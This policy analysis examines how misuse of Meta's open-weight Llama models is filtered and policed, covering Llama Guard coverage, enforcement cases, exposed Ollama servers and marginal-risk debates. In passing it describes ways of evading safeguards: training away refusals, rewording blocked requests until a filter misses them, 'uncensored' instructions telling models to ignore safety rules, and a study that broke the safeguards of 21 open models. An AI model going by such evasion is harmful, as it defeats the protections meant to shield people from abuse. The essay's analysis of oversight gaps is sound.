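Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to copies of a Llama model, and 600 of them go to services that run a filter. If the filter catches 80% of what it sees, it stops 480 requests. Another 120 get past it, and 400 never meet a filter at all. The share of harmful requests stopped is the coverage multiplied by the detection rate:

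0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

At 60% coverage, a perfect filter would stop only 600. Meta could achieve the same result with the existing filter by raising coverage to 75%. For a widely used open model, persuading more deployers to run a filter may therefore do as much good as improving it.

Coverage also depends on whether abusers use a filtered service, since anyone who holds the weights can leave out the filter and train away the model's own refusals. If half of the 600 requests moved from filtered services to unfiltered private copies, the same filter would stop 240 instead of 480. Filters therefore help more with careless or impulsive requests, and with bad answers that nobody wanted, than with someone determined to cause harm.

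There is little evidence of how many deployers filter their traffic. In December 2023 Meta counted over 100 million downloads of Llama models and named 20 partners for its work on safety tools, but neither figure measures the use of filters. Even downloads of Llama Guard would be a poor measure, because one company might download it once and check millions of messages, while a researcher might download it and never put it into a product.

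When Meta runs a model itself, it can make sure the safeguards stay on. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a closed version of Muse Spark that reasons at greater length. Tests without safeguards could not rule out a "high risk" in chemistry and biology, and Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower" only after accounting for its protections. That rating applies to the model as a chat service inside Meta AI.

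### What Meta learns when a filter blocks a request

Suppose a hospital runs Llama with Llama Guard, and the filter stops an answer that would have encouraged a patient to self-harm. The hospital can keep a record of the exchange, but Meta doesn't see it or any harmful answers the filter misses.

Llama Guard is harder to improve because Meta doesn't see how people use Llama. An API provider can train its filter on harmful requests it missed, but Meta had to find its examples elsewhere. The examples for the first Llama Guard came from Anthropic's dataset, and the multilingual ones added for version 4 came from expert annotators and translations of English text. A filter can learn a lot from such examples, but they may not include tricks that abusers have only recently started using.

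Meta's inability to see how Llama is used also limits what anyone can do about persistent abusers. A filter classifies one conversation at a time, and a user whose request it blocks can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting through, someone who tried five times would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. A deployer that keeps records can notice the repeated attempts, but Meta can't see them and so can't warn other deployers about the user.

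## How deliberate misuse of Llama is detected and answered

Meta can't suspend someone who misuses a downloaded copy of Llama. It has to rely on its acceptable use policy, reports from other people and legal action.

### What the acceptable use policy can do

Meta (2024) told the NTIA that the policy forbids using Llama to break the law, plan activities that could injure or kill people, or deliberately deceive others. The policy also forbids military use and espionage.

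Meta can't enforce these rules until it learns that someone has broken them. It takes reports by email, but the sender must have noticed the misuse and know that Llama was involved. A parent who receives a letter asking for money from someone posing as their son can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

If Meta learns of a violation, it could withdraw the abuser's licence and sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. To sue, it would have to identify the defendant and find a court with jurisdiction over them. It could also ask a website to remove a modified version of Llama, or a cloud company to act against a customer. Small models can run on a laptop, but these requests have a better chance with large models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

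In November 2024, Transformer asked Meta how it enforces Llama's terms and how often. Meta did not reply, and the publication found no public case of enforcement. Meta may have acted privately, and the terms probably influence businesses that have customers and a reputation to protect. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that malicious users can easily ignore such restrictions.

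### A military chatbot described in a published paper

Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belong to the Chinese army's leading research academy. They fine-tuned the model to answer military questions and help process intelligence, and hoped to extend it to training simulations and command decisions.

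Journalists and outside analysts read about ChatBIT in a paper the researchers had published that June, which named the model they used. Meta's own reporting channels played no part in Reuters' account. If the researchers had kept the work secret, as military researchers often do, journalists and analysts would not have had a paper to read.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta could say that the researchers had broken its rules, but it could not take the model back, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military academy would have been unlikely to succeed.

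Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT could do much. It used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Pineau called "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. But the researchers were adapting a model that Meta had already trained, which takes far less data. Meta turned Llama 2 into the first Llama Guard with about 10,500 examples. The size of the dataset is therefore weak evidence of whether ChatBIT works. Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and the paper did not say whether anyone was using it.

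### A surveillance tool found through ChatGPT accounts

In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media. According to the pitches, which OpenAI could not verify, the tool looked for posts about Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights protests, and sent what it found to Chinese authorities.

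One account also asked ChatGPT to debug code that seemed to run the tool. The model that appeared most often in the code was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, run through Ollama, a free program for running models on a personal computer.

OpenAI learned of the tool from the sales pitches and of its apparent use of Llama from the code. "Threat actors sometimes give us a glimpse" of their activities elsewhere, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told Axios. If the operator had also debugged the code with Llama, OpenAI might have learned of the tool but not which model it used.

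OpenAI could close the ChatGPT accounts, but neither it nor Meta could see whether anyone had deployed the tool. OpenAI wrote that assessing the impact would require information from several parties, including the operators of any open-source models involved. But if the surveillance team ran Llama on its own machines, the team was the operator. At most, Meta could have tried to identify the people behind the accounts with OpenAI's help and then taken legal action.

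### A survey of exposed servers

Ollama, a program for running models, accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. In January 2026, *Silent Brothers*, a survey by the security companies SentinelLABS and Censys, reported 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Llama was the most common model family, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2.

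About 36% of these hosts appeared in only one observation, while a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. Almost half of all hosts advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. At least 201 had standard "uncensored" instructions, which tell a model to disregard its safety rules.

The true number could be much higher, because the researchers could see the instructions of only about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity, according to *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters story republished by LexisNexis.

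The survey measures opportunities for abuse better than abuse itself. Many owners may have exposed their computers by mistake, which would let strangers use them to write spam at the owners' expense. The scans also couldn't reach private copies that accept no outside requests, which a careful criminal would use.

The policy does not forbid running Llama on an exposed server in itself, so Meta would also need evidence of what people did with it. It could then contact the host. The largest cloud companies hosted about a third of the exposed computers, and they can shut down a customer's machine. But nobody has that power over a computer in someone's home, and SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for almost a fifth of the infrastructure.

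Reuters asked Meta what responsibility developers have for such misuse and how people might report it. A spokesperson declined to answer but pointed to Meta's protection tools and its guide to responsible use. Rachel Adams, who leads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that labs are not responsible for every misuse but should anticipate foreseeable harm, document risks, and provide tools and guidance. Meta's reply addressed only the tools and guidance, which help honest deployers but don't detect anyone who declines to use them.

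### Whether Llama adds to the risk

Meta's first reply to such cases is that regulators should judge a release by its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues, who apply the idea to intentional misuse, compare the danger with and without open models. In simple terms:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" recommends estimating the risk that open models add by first specifying who would misuse a model and how, then describing the existing risk and the existing defences. The next steps are to give evidence of the added risk and assess how easily society could defend against it. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

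They worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in early 2024, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and a closed provider would struggle to tell a criminal from an engineer checking their own code. They considered the marginal risk from fake intimate images considerable, because open image models let non-experts make pictures of specific people on an ordinary laptop or phone and had already been used to harm people.

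Meta cited this paper in its submission to the NTIA, but illustrated marginal risk with phishing, where it is easier to dismiss. The paper supports Meta only in part. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they examined were incomplete, so those studies could show neither that open models had increased the risk nor that the risk was low. Pineau was one of the paper's 25 authors, and two others worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, though all wrote in a personal capacity.

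The marginal-risk argument is a good defence of Llama in the surveillance case. The account used to debug the tool was also used to work on other code that referred to Qwen and DeepSeek, two families of Chinese models. Without Llama, the operators could probably have used one of those.

But the argument weakens when developers apply it repeatedly, because ten releases that each add a little to what the previous one made possible can look harmless individually and still add a lot together. The NTIA accepted marginal risk as its standard, but warned that distributing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

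### The comparison with a web search

Zuckerberg's comparison of models with search engines was reasonable when he made it in July 2024. Meta's uplift studies supported it, and the NTIA wrote that month that no current model gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already online. But the NTIA warned that this could change if models became much better at multi-step reasoning.

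Models have since become better at reasoning and using tools. In SentinelLABS's survey, 26% of hosts had models designed for multi-step reasoning. A model that can reason and use tools may do part of the work that a search engine leaves to the reader. Meta's own tests of a closed Muse Spark model could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk before accounting for its safeguards. That result is not a direct comparison with web search, but it means the reassuring results for Llama 3 can't be assumed to apply to newer models.

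A fair comparison between an open model and a search engine uses the model without its safeguards, since abusers can remove them. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026).

### Whether larger actors can check smaller ones

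Zuckerberg's other answer to misuse in 2024 was that "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors", a line that the Columbia Journalism Review quoted. For this to protect people, several things have to be true:

- The defenders have models at least as good as the attackers' and use them.
- Extra computing power helps defence at least as much as attack.
- Defenders can act in time without seeing how the attacker uses the model.
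- The abuser is the smaller party.

Defenders probably have better models, at least for a while. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, though the gap has narrowed. Meta also gives defenders time to prepare by keeping its strongest models closed.

It is less certain that defenders can turn this lead into protection, because they have to deal with every usable flaw, while an attacker needs to find only one. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated flaw-finding as low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better tools, invest in using them, and not face a dramatic shift in favour of attack. Those conditions may hold for a large bank but not for a small hospital with old software.

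Defenders can stop some misuse without seeing how the model was used. A spam filter can block a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and Meta told the NTIA that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, works no matter how an attacker writes the message. Investigators can also start from the damage. Transformer reported that the security company CrowdStrike suspected attackers of using Llama 2 against a North American financial firm in 2023. But starting from the damage does little for harms that leave no visible trace or that nobody can undo.

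In two of the three cases, the suspected abuser was also a large actor. ChatBIT came from military institutions, and the surveillance tool was supposedly meant to help a government watch protesters. The protesters could have used Llama too, but that wouldn't have stopped anyone from reading their public posts.

### Zuckerberg's 2026 essay and its critics

On 10 August 2026, in *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg made this balance of power the basis of Meta's approach to safety. He argued that superintelligence would be dangerous if one company or government controlled it, and safer if everyone had it. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence "could likely break into almost any technical system", he wrote, but if everyone had one, they would use it to strengthen those systems. He no longer compared models with web search, a comparison that would not fit a tool this powerful.

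He expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. As evidence that open models help defenders, he cited Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which had recently used them to repair flaws while handling a security incident. But he acknowledged that critical systems need faster repairs in the near term. He proposed that AI companies send engineers to help the government and give it access to unfinished versions of new models, so that it can find and fix weaknesses before release. Defence would then depend less on detecting individual abusers, though critical infrastructure would benefit sooner than small organisations.

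The argument is weaker for biological and chemical weapons. Zuckerberg noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He favoured controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". But by then someone may already have been hurt, and Meta could apply the new strategy only to later models, because it can't recall the weights it has released.

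He also wanted AI companies to help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems. Meta can't identify someone running a private copy of Llama, and it would have a similar problem on its own servers, where the essay promises a "fully private mode" in which even Meta could not see a user's information. Meta could still close an account there if the police identified its owner, but it couldn't read the conversations that might have led it to the abuser.

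The essay added one check before release, under which Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the plan. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. He objects to building superintelligence at all, so his objection would apply even if Meta kept every model closed and monitored every user.

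Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* calls Zuckerberg's instinct to avoid a single controlling power reasonable, but argues that competition between powerful actors does not by itself create checks and balances. Courts, for example, need rules and the power to enforce their judgments as well as two capable lawyers. Zuckerberg's proposals for the government would provide some of these checks, but they depend on companies cooperating.

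### Who the NTIA wanted to do the monitoring

In July 2024, after receiving 332 comments, the NTIA advised against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Restrictions would also have made that evidence harder to gather, and developers in other countries could still have released similar models.

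The NTIA recommended that the federal government monitor the risks rather than leave this to Meta or the open-source community. The government would collect evidence about models and their effects and compare it with warning thresholds set for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold, officials could consider responses such as restricting access to weights. They would also track how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, because restrictions work best before a dangerous ability reaches an open model.

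This plan could warn officials that a new kind of model would help attackers, but unlike an API provider's logs, it would not reveal which users were committing fraud. The NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks, and that evidence of danger might emerge only after a model's release.

The agency's report also mostly left out models with fewer than 10 billion weights, because President Biden's order had asked about larger ones. The Llama model named in the surveillance tool's code was below that size, with 8 billion weights.
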